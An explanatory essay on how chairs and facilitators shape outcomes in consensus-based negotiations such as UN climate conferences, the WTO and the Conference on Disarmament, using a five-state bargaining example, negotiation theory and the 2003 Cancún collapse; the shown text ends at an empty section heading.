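# How chairs and facilitators shape outcomes in consensus-based international negotiations

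## Consensus, chairs and facilitators

Governments negotiate many international agreements by consensus, which means that a decision passes without a vote if no state present formally objects. UN climate conferences work this way, as do the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiates arms-control treaties. Since any state can block a decision, a draft has to be tolerable to all of them, and much depends on the people who run the talks. The chair presides and asks certain delegates or ministers, called facilitators, to each handle one part of the agenda. Chairs and facilitators cannot overrule a state that objects, but they can influence what the states discuss, who meets whom, what the draft contains and when it comes up for adoption.

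COP31, the 31st yearly conference of the states that have joined the UN climate convention (its "parties"), is an example of the rule at work. It met in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, ran almost 48 hours over time and closed without adopting its cover decision, the overarching political text. Murat Kurum, the conference president and Türkiye's environment minister, told the closing plenary that the text had failed because "there are parties that object to this text", according to Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026). It failed even though many developing countries had said they were willing to adopt it despite its faults, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network. The same plenary adopted decisions on finance, technology and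 adaptation, to which nobody objected.

### What counts as consensus

Few treaties define consensus. The best-known definition is in a footnote to Article IX of the Marrakesh Agreement, the 1994 treaty that set up the WTO. Under it, a WTO body has reached consensus when no member present at the meeting "formally objects" to the proposal. Naidu (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, a note for the South Centre (an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries), splits this into three conditions that must all hold: a WTO body meets, members are present, and none of them formally objects. Article 161 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 1982) defines consensus more briefly as "the absence of any formal objection".

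The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) does not have its own definition of consensus. Its secretariat's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (2017) uses a 2002 opinion from the UN Legal Counsel. Under that opinion, states adopt a text by general agreement and without a vote, and a state can join the consensus without favouring every element of the text.

Presence matters because a state that is not in the room cannot object. Twenty-four developing-country members of the WTO had no mission in Geneva in 2002, according to South Centre's *Institutional Governance and Decision-Making Processes in the WTO* (2003).

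Strict unanimity is more demanding than consensus because every state must actively vote in favour. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a text but does not want to be the one to block it can stay silent. *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations* (2010) plays down the difference in a footnote, on the ground that both rules require every party's assent and so constrain the chair equally. Both rules do give every party a veto, but consensus puts the burden on the objector, who must act publicly to block a text.

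The effect of an abstention depends on the decision method. Under the voting clause in the climate convention's draft rules, only "yes" and "no" votes count. Suppose 150 states are present, 60 vote yes, 30 vote no and 60 abstain. The proposal has 60 of 90 votes, exactly two thirds, and passes with the active support of 40% of the states present. Under strict unanimity, a single abstention would defeat it. Under consensus, the 60 abstainers would not block the decision, but any one of the 30 opponents could do so by objecting.

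A state that can live with a text but dislikes part of it has a milder option. It can let the decision pass and put a reservation, or a statement of how it interprets the text, on the record. The UNFCCC (2025) secretariat, in its current guide for presiding officers, advises chairs to hear such statements after adoption where possible, and to treat a statement as a block only if the state explicitly objects at the moment of adoption. If a delegate's words are unclear, the chair should pause and ask. Once a state confirms that it objects, the chair can appeal to it to accept a recorded reservation instead, suspend the meeting for more talks, or put the item off. (Chairs have sometimes declared consensus over a protest, and such rulings are controversial.)

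Reservations can also weaken the formal status of an outcome. At the second climate conference, in 1996, Australia, New Zealand, Russia and some oil exporters had reservations about parts of a ministerial declaration, and the conference "took note" of it without adopting it, according to the trade and development bulletin SUNS (1996).

Some bodies also treat silence as consent outside meetings. In a silence procedure, the chair circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft passes unless someone objects in time. On 20 February 2026, the chair of the WTO's Negotiating Group on Rules sent members a draft decision on fisheries subsidies. He wrote that he would recommend sending it to ministers unless members indicated otherwise by the close of business on 2 March. After members reacted, he began to consider holding a formal meeting instead. Earlier uses at the WTO had mostly concerned more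 minor matters. In November 2024, for instance, the budget committee agreed at a meeting to use the procedure for changes to the staff pension plan.

Naidu objects that without a meeting delegates lose the right to take the floor, raise points of order and formally register a position. This objection would be decisive if the text were a final decision, because the Article IX footnote presupposes a meeting. It has less force here, because ministers would still have had to adopt the text at their conference. But a small delegation following several processes at once may miss a deadline, and its silence then looks the same as consent. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) sensibly argues that the WTO's procedural rules could include silence procedures but could not alter the treaty's standard of consensus.

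### The voting rule that climate negotiators never adopted

UN rules of procedure typically call for consensus but allow a vote as a last resort. The climate secretariat followed that pattern in its draft rules for the first conference, COP1, in 1995. It modelled them on those of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste and other precedents, and the voting clause, draft Rule 42, was unremarkable by UN standards, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*. Under the Basel rules, two thirds of the parties present and voting can decide a matter of substance once attempts at consensus have failed. The secretariat of the UN desertification convention (UNCCD) has cited the Basel rules as a possible model for its own.

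UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) puts all of Rule 42 in square brackets, which mark text that the parties have not agreed. The rule has two versions. Alternative A would allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort, with exceptions that also contain brackets. For example, negotiators had not settled whether a new protocol should need consensus or three quarters of the votes. Alternative B would require consensus on substance and leave only financial matters to a two-thirds vote.

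Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies objected to the last-resort vote, according to the environmental magazine Grist. The UNFCCC secretariat (1997) later recalled that COP1 could not adopt its rules and decided to apply the draft without Rule 42. Every later conference has renewed that arrangement. "Adoption of the rules of procedure" was still agenda item 2(b) in UNFCCC's *COP 31* listing, 31 years after COP1.

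The parties need consensus to adopt a voting rule, so any state that fears losing votes can block it. Other provisions still allow votes on a few matters. For example, three quarters of the parties voting can amend the convention, and a simple majority can overturn a chair's ruling on a point of order. The UNFCCC guide of 2025 lists only one vote in the history of the process. A party appealed against a chair's ruling, the chair called for a show of hands, and only that party voted for the appeal.

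The WTO follows much the same practice, though its legal position is different. Article IX permits a vote where consensus fails, yet members have hardly ever held one. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, cites the vote on Ecuador's accession in the mid-1990s as a rare case. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body, thinks members avoid voting because they highly value consensus, which gives small states an equal voice, at least in theory, and makes governments more likely to comply with decisions because they did not oppose them. The treaty does require consensus for some decisions, such as adding a plurilateral agreement, which binds only the members who join it.

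The rules of the Conference on Disarmament are even stricter, requiring consensus for all decisions and providing no vote to fall back on. A frustrated majority there would have to change the rules before it could vote, which itself takes consensus, whereas one at the WTO could lawfully vote but chooses not to.

### Who runs a negotiation

Climate conferences have the fullest set of presiding and facilitating roles, and other bodies use versions of them. The conference elects its president, usually a minister of the host country, by acclamation at the opening plenary. The presidency, and in effect the job of hosting, normally rotates among the UN's five regional groups (Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others). Under draft Rule 23, the president opens and closes the session, gives delegates the floor, rules on points of order, announces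 decisions and has "complete control of the proceedings". The same rule places the president under the authority of the conference.

COP31 divided the job. Kurum presided and brought down the gavel, while Australia's Chris Bowen held the title of President of Negotiations.

A bureau advises the president. Its eleven members are the president, seven vice-presidents, the chairs of the two permanent subsidiary bodies that prepare decisions, and a rapporteur. Each regional group has two seats and the small island states have one. The draft rules explicitly give the bureau only one task, checking delegates' credentials, and the rest of its role has developed through practice. The regional groups exist mainly for elections to posts like these. In substantive negotiations, states speak through negotiating groups, such as the Group of 77 and China or the European Union, which are based on shared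 interests as well as geography.

Under the president, pairs of facilitators do most of the detailed work, usually one from a developed and one from a developing country. In "contact groups", a slightly more formal setting, they are called co-chairs. Each pair has a mandate for one agenda item and reports back to the body that appointed it. Facilitators rely heavily on the secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare the provisional agenda in agreement with the president, write speaking notes, give procedural advice and help draft the texts. The staff are international civil servants and may not take instructions from any government.

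At the WTO, chairs of the regular bodies are mostly ambassadors resident in Geneva who serve for a year, so members without a Geneva mission are almost automatically excluded. So are members more than a year behind on their dues. Between 1995 and 2003, by the South Centre's count, Hong Kong held a chair seven times and Costa Rica six, while many developing countries never held one.

Chairs and facilitators are supposed to be impartial. Draft Rule 22 of the climate convention bars the president from also exercising the rights of a national representative, and the president's country must name someone else to speak for it. Under WTO guidelines from 2002, chairs should be "impartial and objective" and aim for consensus. However, the UNFCCC secretariat tells chairs that they need not step aside merely because the meeting is discussing an issue that concerns their own country.

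When the chair is also a serving minister, this separation is weaker than it looks. Someone else can represent the country, but the minister still belongs to a government that has positions on the text and, as host, would like a visible success. A president can be fair between other states and still prefer almost any agreement to a failure at home. Facilitators attract related suspicions. In July 2026, several WTO members protested that facilitators could not selectively confine a discussion to the first few items on its agenda, as Kanth (2026) reported in *WTO*.

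### The life of a draft

An invented paragraph shows how these people fit together. Suppose a climate conference takes up flood-warning systems. A group of low-lying states proposes that developed countries "shall provide finance for" such systems within five years. A group of donor states would rather have all parties "share information on" them. The opening plenary assigns the item to informal consultations under two co-facilitators, who listen to a first round of statements and then, with the secretariat's help, put both proposals into one sentence:

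> [Developed country Parties] [All Parties] [shall] [should] [provide finance for] [share information on] flood-warning systems [within five years].

The sentence contains three pairs of alternatives and a final phrase that may be kept or deleted, so it has sixteen possible readings. It has no official status. It shows delegates where they disagree, and the co-facilitators will revise it after each round. Real sessions look much like this. At the climate talks in June 2025, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported on one item where the EU, Japan, Canada and New Zealand wanted to delete a section of the co-facilitators' draft, developing countries wanted to keep it, and the co-facilitators went off to write another version.

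Line-by-line talks in a full room are slow, so the co-facilitators send a dozen delegates to a side room. Negotiators call such a meeting an "informal informal". The formal rules of procedure do not apply there, and the group cannot make decisions, only bring proposed wording back to the full room. After two evenings, it reports that the donors will accept the five-year deadline if "shall" becomes "should". Negotiators still have to settle the harder questions of who acts and whether they owe money or only information.

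With two days left the co-facilitators report that they are stuck, and the president takes over. She sees the main groups one by one, then calls a few of them together as "friends of the chair", and issues a chair's text, a draft on her own responsibility:

> All Parties should support flood-warning systems within five years, with developed country Parties taking the lead.

The president's sentence removes the brackets. "Support" can mean money or information, so each side can tell its government that the word means what it wanted. She needed no mandate to write the sentence, but any party may refuse even to consider it, and she would then have to withdraw it. Secretariat staff may well have drafted it, but it never goes out under their name.

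If no one refuses, the secretariat translates the text into the six official UN languages and publishes it as an "L-document" (L for limited distribution). This signals that the text is ready for the closing plenary but doesn't guarantee its adoption. The president proposes adoption at the plenary, and one delegate says that his government has serious concerns about the deadline. The president asks whether he is objecting. When he says he is not, she brings down the gavel, and his statement goes into the report of the session.

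If he had said yes, the paragraph would have been dropped, at least for that year. Under draft Rule 16, an unfinished item moves automatically to the next session's agenda, but the talks on it restart from scratch, with no guarantee that anyone will pick up the old text. Facilitators who expect this try to get the parties to agree on a short procedural conclusion with a footnote pointing to the latest draft, which preserves it as the starting point. Parties can still reach agreement on a deferred item later. Negotiators working on the global goal on adaptation failed to agree and sent their text on to Antalya under Rule 16, as Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* explains, and in Antalya the parties adopted a decision on that goal. They also applied Rule 16 to three other items, including the one on how the climate talks make decisions, Chatterjee and Kung report.

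## What a chair can change when every state has a veto

A chair who cannot overrule any state can still influence the result if more than one outcome is acceptable to all the states. The chair's influence depends on the range of outcomes they would all accept in place of the status quo (whatever holds if the talks fail). A small example with five states shows how wide that range is and what can widen it.

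### Five states and one number

Suppose states A, B, C, D and E are negotiating a pollution limit on a scale where 0 is the status quo and higher numbers are stricter. Their ideal levels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Each state accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its ideal as the status quo is. A accepts anything up to 4, because 4 is as far from its ideal of 2 as the status quo is. In general, a state with ideal *x* accepts anything up to 2*x*.

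The table lists each state's gain from each of four possible proposals. The gain is how many steps closer the proposal is to the state's ideal than the status quo is.

| State | Ideal | Highest it accepts | Gain at 2 | Gain at 4 | Gain at 6 | Gain at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
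| E | 9 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Under consensus, the highest number that can pass is 4, because A would object to anything higher. (A gains nothing at exactly 4, and the example assumes that it stays silent.) All five states would prefer a higher number to anything below 2, so the range that matters is 2 to 4. Within it, A wants a lower number and the other four want a higher one. A chair could pick either 2 or 4 and still get the text accepted. All five states gain equally at 2, while choosing 4 doubles the other four states' gains and leaves A with none.

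A majority of three would accept far more. C, D and E would all take anything up to 12 over the status quo, though even E, the keenest, wants no more than 9. If the chair came from E and could make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, a majority would give her 9, while consensus would give her 4 at most. (If states could keep amending the proposal, a majority would settle on 6, because at least three of the five prefer 6 to any other number.)

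Consensus can get past 4 if the keener states compensate the others. A proposal of 6 leaves A 2 units worse off than the status quo. C, D and E gain 6 each, so they can give A 2 units between them and still be well ahead. B gains 2 and so accepts too, but it did better at 4 and may hold out for compensation of its own. C, D and E can compensate B as well, because moving from 4 to 6 gives them 6 extra units in all, while A and B lose 4. Moving from 6 to 8 is not worthwhile, since D and E together gain 4 and the other three lose 6. Compensation can also take forms other than money. In a package, A might give way on pollution in return for a concession on something else.

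The other option is to leave A out. The remaining four can agree on 8, B's limit. Whether an agreement at 8 among four states is better than one at 4 among five depends on how much of the pollution comes from A.

### The law of the least ambitious program

Arild Underdal, a political scientist, stated the logic behind the ceiling of 4 in a 1980 book on fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious program" applies when an arrangement needs agreement among all significant parties and they consider it "only on its own merits". In such cases, he wrote, collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". People often call such a result the lowest common denominator. The law sets an upper limit, which is 4 in the example, though A would prefer 2.

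According to *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006), the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it is meant to cover, that states choose their positions by the consequences they expect, and that each state cares only about its own payoff.

Each route past 4 relaxes one of Underdal's conditions. When C, D and E pay A, the states no longer consider the pollution limit only on its own merits. Underdal accepted that side-payments, arguments or political pressure could move a reluctant party. When the others leave A out, they treat it as dispensable. Underdal allowed for this in 1998, when he added that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. Hovi and Sprinz note that even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force after the United States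 had repudiated it. In *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, Victor (2006) thought Underdal's pessimism was justified and argued that overcoming the law meant limiting the key climate agreements to fewer, carefully chosen countries.

Hovi and Sprinz think people apply the law too widely, and they give four reasons. The first is that not every body needs unanimity. The EU and much of the UN can decide without it, but their own figures for environmental agreements rather support Underdal. In the database Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity and consensus make up 47% of the formal decision rules and 79% of the rules states use in practice.

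Their next two points, both about the status quo, are stronger. Underdal's law assumes that if talks fail, each state goes its own way, but often an earlier agreement stays in force. Suppose the five states adopted a limit of 3 some years ago, and it holds until they change it. A would like to cut it to 2, but any of the others can block that. The others would like to raise it to 4, but A can block that. Once the states have adopted any number from 2 to 9, they cannot change it by consensus alone, because every change makes at least one of them worse off. An existing agreement therefore lets the veto protect the most ambitious state as well as the least ambitious one.

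The UN's sanctions on Iraq worked in a similar way, though the Security Council does not use consensus. Any permanent member could have vetoed the sanctions in 1990, but once they were in place, any could veto lifting them. In the EU in 1996 and 1997, a group of governments led by the UK wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice. Their proposal would have meant less integration than the existing treaties, and it failed because treaty changes needed unanimity.

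This makes a chair's choice between 2 and 4 matter more, since the states may be unable to revise the number later. The effect is weaker where a dissatisfied state can withdraw without losing much. If A can easily leave the pollution agreement, the others cannot use their veto to hold it to 3.

The fourth reason is the order of decisions, which the chair can set directly. Suppose the states consider two texts in turn, one at 2 and one at 3, and drop whichever one fails. If the chair puts 3 first, A can block it, knowing that the others will then accept 2 rather than nothing. If she puts 2 first, E can block it, knowing that A will then accept 3 rather than nothing. In both cases, the text considered last passes. Hovi and Sprinz show this with two states and conclude that the same rule and the same preferences can produce either the more or the less ambitious program.

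The result holds only if a rejected text cannot come back and no state can credibly threaten to reject the last one. Neither is a safe assumption at a real conference, where old wording often returns in a new draft. Still, a chair who controls the timetable has some influence even when every state knows exactly what it wants.

### Why states hide their limits

The example has so far assumed that everyone knows everyone else's ideal, but real delegations conceal theirs. A has good reason to claim that it can't accept more than 2, because the others will settle for 2 if they believe it. E has good reason to claim that it would rather have no agreement than anything below 3. If both stick to these claims, no number seems acceptable to everyone and the talks collapse, although all five would accept 3.

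Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, calls this "negotiation failure" and distinguishes it from cases where the states learn each other's true preferences and find that no deal would beat their alternatives. Honesty is risky. If a state admits it could accept 4, the others may push it to 4 and give it nothing in return. It also loses the chance to present the move from 2 to 4 as a painful concession and ask for a favour in exchange. The same problem inflates side-payments. A needs 2 units to accept a limit of 6, but it can claim to need 5, and the others can't easily check.

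The problem gets worse with more parties, since each has to guess the limits of all the others. States also disagree about several issues at once, so they cannot be placed on a single scale as A to E can.

### What states hand over to a chair

Tallberg, a political scientist at Stockholm University, argues that governments guard their authority closely but still give a chair power over the process because of three problems, which he calls negotiation failure, agenda failure and representation failure.

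Agenda failure happens when states make too many proposals, make too few workable ones, or keep shifting from one to another. Part of Tallberg's argument comes from research on legislatures. When a majority decides an issue with several dimensions, any proposal can lose to another, and members may never settle on one. This matters less under consensus, where a majority alone cannot replace one proposal with another. But 150 delegations with their own drafts still need someone to decide what they will discuss first, so states let the chair manage the agenda.

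Representation failure arises when a group of states has to deal with outsiders, such as another organisation or a country that wants to join. The member states cannot all speak at once, so they let the chair speak for them. This function is important in the EU but matters less to how a global conference agrees on a text.

A chair can overcome negotiation failure by brokering deals. States seldom give her formal power to do this, but they get into the habit of telling her privately what they can accept and letting her write a single text to replace the competing drafts. Suppose state A tells her it could go as high as 4, and state E tells her it could go as low as 3. She can propose 3 as her own idea without revealing what either told her, and neither has to make the first concession in public.

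These tasks give the chair information and control over procedure. She hears more about each state's limits than the other states do. With the secretariat's help, she also comes to know the subject and the procedure unusually well, and she knows better than the states do how much she has influenced the result. Her control over procedure lets her influence when the talks move from one stage to the next, how often delegates meet and in what format, and whether they work from rival drafts or a single text. In each session, she decides who speaks and sums up what the meeting has agreed.

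Tallberg distinguishes two effects a chair can have on the outcome. The first is efficiency, which means the chair helps the states reach a deal that no other deal could improve on for all of them. In the five-state example, she moves them from 0, or from a weak compromise at 1, to somewhere between 2 and 4. The second is distribution, or who gains. Among the efficient deals that everyone would accept, she steers towards the one closest to her own preference, so a chair from A would aim for 2 and a chair from E for 4. Both could truthfully say they had found a compromise acceptable to all. In practice the two effects usually occur together, which makes the distributional effect hard to see.

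In Tallberg's account, states sometimes find an efficient deal by themselves, and then the chair adds nothing.

### Whether private talks reveal the truth

An obvious objection to this account of brokerage is that A might lie to the chair about its limit, just as it would to E. A knows that the chair will use what she hears to write the text, so it has the same reason to say that it can go no higher than 2.

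*When is shuttle diplomacy worth the commute?* turns this objection into a formal result. In its model, a mediator goes back and forth between the disputants and relies on them to tell her what they want. Because they have an incentive to lie to her, they can reach no outcome through her that they could not also reach by talking directly before they bargain.

Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, the mediator repeatedly meets each party in private, helps it work out what a settlement is worth to it, and proposes terms along the way. This procedure can always lead to an efficient settlement, which is not always possible without the repeated steps.

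The two results are compatible. Private talks are of little use if each state knows its limit precisely and wants only to disguise it. They are more useful if states are still working out what they could accept, as a delegation may well be when it first sees a draft and has to ask its capital for instructions. The result about cancelled advantages applies only to a mediator who passes on information, whereas a conference chair also writes text and sets the order of business. She can also learn about A's limit from its allies, its public record and the secretariat, as well as from A itself.

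Tallberg's case for private talks therefore needs some qualification. A chair gets better information in them than in plenary, but she still cannot fully trust it.

### When a biased chair is more believable

The chair must also persuade others of what she has learned. If she now believes A really will block anything above 2, she has to convince B, C, D and E, who want to hold out for 4 and suspect that A is bluffing.

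Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a neutral chair is not the one states trust most. The paper models two states in a dispute that could end in war. The first state is content with how things stand and must decide how much to concede without knowing whether its opponent would fight. A mediator has inconclusive evidence about this and tells the first state what she thinks.

If the first state hears that its opponent is resolute rather than weak, it concedes more and the risk of war falls. A mediator who cares only about peace therefore has a reason to say that the opponent will fight, whatever her evidence suggests. The first state knows she has this incentive, so it ignores what she says.

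A mediator who shares some of the first state's preferences would be glad to see it concede less, so she tells it when she thinks the opponent is weak. The first state can therefore believe her when she warns that the opponent is strong. In Kydd's numerical illustration, the first state starts with a 50% belief that its opponent is unwilling to fight, and the mediator's evidence is right 60% of the time. Her report, if the first state believes it, moves that belief to 60% or 40%. That modest shift can change the offer. But a mediator who is too biased, or "more royalist than the king", would hide a real danger to prevent a concession, so the first state could not trust her reassurances.

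Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with the British, and Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Russian officials warned President Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms, and Kydd argues that he believed the warning because it came from a friend. Two cases cannot prove the argument, and Kydd mentions another explanation, in which Russia no longer sided with Milošević and the threat of invasion made little difference.

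Kydd also cites Christopher Gelpi's study of international crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that states that had started a challenge did worse when the mediator was their ally. This fits the idea that a biased mediator wins concessions from the side she favours. However, many of those mediators were great powers, which may simply have pressured their allies.

The incentives carry over fairly well to the five states, although a failed climate text does not lead to war. A chair who wants any agreement at all has a reason to tell the keen states that A will block 4, because a text at 2 is more likely to pass. They may therefore ignore her even when she is right. When a chair who plainly wants high ambition tells them to settle for less, they have more reason to listen. A host minister who needs a visible success is less credible, even if neutral between A and E.

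Climate conferences usually pair a facilitator from a developed country with one from a developing country. By Kydd's logic, this may also be useful because each can warn their own side that the other side is not bluffing.

The model covers only the task of warning a party that the other side will not budge. It does not show that a biased chair would be better at drafting a text or running a meeting, tasks for which states may want someone they regard as fair. Credibility may also come from sources other than bias. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that deception is riskier for mediators from democracies, because their media are more likely to expose it.

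### What restrains a chair

The need for consensus limits a chair more than anything else does. In the five-state example, a chair whose ideal is 9 can get no more than 4, and if A's ideal were 1, the chair could get no more than 2. A chair whose ideal is 3 could get exactly that, and nobody would notice any steering.

A chair's influence also depends on who may submit proposals. Where only one body has that right, as in parts of the EU's work, a chair who wants something on the agenda has to persuade that body to propose it. If every state may submit proposals, the chair's own government can do it for her. Tallberg points out that this also helps her indirectly, because states faced with too many proposals are more willing to let the chair write a single text.

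States can also limit the chair through how they fill the post. If the post rotates, no government holds it for long, and each tolerates some self-interest in the others because its own turn will come. If states elect the chair, they can pick someone from a country with moderate or weak preferences on the issue, limit the term, or choose two co-chairs who watch each other. If they appoint an international official, the chair should be less biased towards any one country, but such officials tend to favour the organisation's goals and so side with the more ambitious states on each issue.

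Close supervision of the chair can backfire. In an earlier version of the theory, *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, Tallberg (2002) notes that a broker needs some privacy. If a delegation thinks the others will find out what it told the chair, it will tell her nothing useful.

The earlier version also includes informal restraints on the chair. Other states expect her to be neutral and to get results. Breaking either norm can damage her reputation, which matters more if she will deal with the same governments again. But the two norms often conflict, since putting together a deal may mean favouring some states over others, so she can partly defend breaking one by pointing to the other. If E complains that a text at 2 favours A, she can answer that it was the only way to get an agreement. States are likely to be more forgiving of partiality when delay would harm them.

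In this account, the chair obeys norms to avoid the consequences of breaking them. Tallberg also outlines a rival view from sociology, in which chairs follow norms because they want to do what is right for someone in their position. On that view, a chair's influence comes from legitimacy and good arguments, and she can lose it quickly by seeming partisan. Officials and scholars have often doubted that the EU's rotating presidency has much power. In *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, Tallberg quotes Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the EU Council's legal service, who called it a "responsabilité sans pouvoir" (responsibility without power).

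If chairs use the post for their own ends, the five states should agree on a number closer to 4 when E presides and closer to 2 when A does. If chairs mainly try to live up to the role, or have no real power, the number should be about the same whichever of the two presides.

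## Setting the agenda and choosing who meets

In the five-state example, changing only the order in which two texts were taken up changed which one passed. Chairs of real conferences make similar choices before there is a text to adopt. They propose which subjects the meeting will take up and when, and they decide which delegates will discuss them in a small group without the others.

### The agenda at Cancún

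In September 2003, trade ministers from the WTO's 146 members met for five days in Cancún, Mexico. They were supposed to give direction to the Doha Round, trade talks that had begun in Qatar two years earlier. Four of the most disputed items were investment, competition policy, transparency in government procurement, and trade facilitation (simpler customs procedures), known as the "Singapore issues" after an earlier conference. The EU and Japan wanted to negotiate WTO rules on all four, but most developing countries did not.

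The two sides disagreed about what the agenda item meant. Ministers at Doha had written that negotiations on the four issues would begin after Cancún, on the basis of an "explicit consensus" about how to conduct them. Khor (2003) explains in *An Analysis of the WTO's Fifth Ministerial Conference* that the EU and Japan took this as a decision to negotiate, with only the methods left to settle. Most developing countries thought it let them veto the start of negotiations. The wording mattered because it determined the status quo. On the developing countries' reading, nobody had to negotiate on the four issues if Cancún failed.

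The Doha Round was also a "single undertaking", in which members would accept the results on every subject as a package. The EU and Japan expected to make concessions on agriculture and wanted the Singapore issues in return. But in a single undertaking, a deadlock on one subject can hold up all the others.

At a WTO ministerial conference, only the chair can call and adjourn meetings, invite participants and choose the topics, according to *World Trade Organization* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO sent staff to the Cancún conference, which was chaired by Mexico's foreign minister, Luis Ernesto Derbez. On the first morning, Derbez referred to a draft declaration from Geneva while presenting the agenda, then asked members to approve the agenda. Many developing countries disliked the draft, but nobody objected. According to South Centre's *Chronology of Events in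 the Cancun WTO Ministerial Conference* (2003), the conference had implicitly accepted the draft as the basis for its talks by not objecting. GAO found that not all members had agreed to use it.

Getting a subject onto the agenda does not guarantee a favorable outcome. West and Central African cotton producers got a separate negotiating group on the first evening, run by the WTO's Director-General. Three days later, Derbez suggested in his revised draft that they diversify out of cotton, and did not mention eliminating the rich-country subsidies they had complained about.

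That draft came out on the fourth day, and most ministers criticised it at a meeting that lasted until 1 am. Derbez then met nine ministers to discuss only the Singapore issues. At about 8.30 am he discussed them with some 30 ministers, and proposed starting negotiations on procurement and trade facilitation and dropping the other two issues. The EU agreed, and later said it could drop procurement as well if there were results on other subjects. Derbez called a break so that ministers could consult their groups. During the break, the African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and the least developed countries decided to refuse all four issues. Korea and Japan would not drop any of them.

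Derbez concluded that without consensus on the Singapore issues there could be none on the rest, and announced that he was closing the conference. Brazil's minister, Celso Amorim, asked him to set those issues aside and turn to agriculture. Singapore's George Yeo suggested the same, according to The Irish Times' *Talks collapse takes delegates by surprise despite signs of failure*. Derbez refused both requests.

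### Did the order matter?

According to the WTO's *Day 5* (2003), Derbez said he started with the Singapore issues because "speech after speech" the night before had been about them. He had hoped to settle them and then move on to agriculture and industrial tariffs. Khor is scathing about how the WTO ran the conference but thinks closing it was rational, because pushing an unpopular text through at the last minute would have caused an open revolt.

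Patricia Hewitt, the British trade minister, thought there had been "a deal to be done" and that Derbez had ended the talks too early. Inside US Trade (2003) reported that EU officials had expected to switch to agriculture while tempers cooled and then return to the Singapore issues. Instead, the 30 or so ministers never got to the agriculture text. Indian delegates also believed a compromise had been close, according to Rediff's *Why Cancun did not succeed* (2003), and members argued about whether a chair could close the meeting at all.

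GAO found that when the African, Caribbean and Pacific ministers met during the break, many were indignant that the closed meeting was discussing the Singapore issues rather than agriculture. They thought a deal on those issues with nothing on farming or cotton was worse than no deal. Their reaction is the best evidence that the order of topics mattered, because Derbez was asking them to make concessions before they knew what they would get in return.

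Reversing the order, however, would have given the EU the same problem, because it would have had to make concessions on farming without knowing whether it would get anything on the Singapore issues. Its negotiator, Pascal Lamy, already had uncertain support from the EU's member states. He had consulted them only briefly and took the lack of explicit opposition as permission to make his offer, according to an account from the Japan Machinery Center. The Parliament of Australia's *The Fifth WTO Ministerial Conference at Cancun* reports that Australian officials thought more talks would probably not have changed the outcome, partly because the EU could hardly ask its members for further concessions once others had rejected that offer.

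I don't think anyone can show that agriculture first would have produced a deal.

The closure is clearer evidence of a chair's influence than the order is, because only Derbez could end the talks, while any member could block an agreement. Even so, ministers approved his short closing statement about half an hour after the final session opened, and none vetoed it to keep the talks going.

### When the agenda itself needs consensus

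Members of the Conference on Disarmament give their president much less control. They must agree by consensus on a programme of work, which settles what they will do about each agenda item. The agenda is too broad to commit any of them. The 2026 agenda has eight items, starting with "cessation of the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament". A state that fears a particular treaty can block the programme of work, which prevents negotiations on that treaty from starting.

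The presidency also passes to another country every few weeks, which leaves each president little time to build support. In June 2013 Iran's ambassador, who was about to hand over the post, proposed a simplified programme. A week later he said that not all members accepted it yet, and he took no formal action. Dalbert (2013) reports in *No action on CD/1952* that no delegation had formally opposed it. A longer presidency might have given him time to find out what the doubters wanted, but they could still have vetoed the programme.

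In August 2013, *CD Reports*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, described the Conference's discussion of a programme of work as 17 years old. By that count, the deadlock began in 1996 and reached 30 years in 2026.

Members have sometimes agreed on ways to keep talking. In 2022, for example, they set up subsidiary bodies (decision reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Each body had to agree on its topics and then adopt its report by consensus, and the full Conference then had to adopt the report by consensus too. A single state could therefore block the same work at several stages.

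Members also adopted a decision on their work in 2025, which Valovaya praised as "commendable progress" in *2026 Session of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026). But in August 2026 the session's last president, from Pakistan, compared the members to bus passengers who cannot agree on a destination, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026). His main task was to get members to adopt the annual report.

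### Who is in the room

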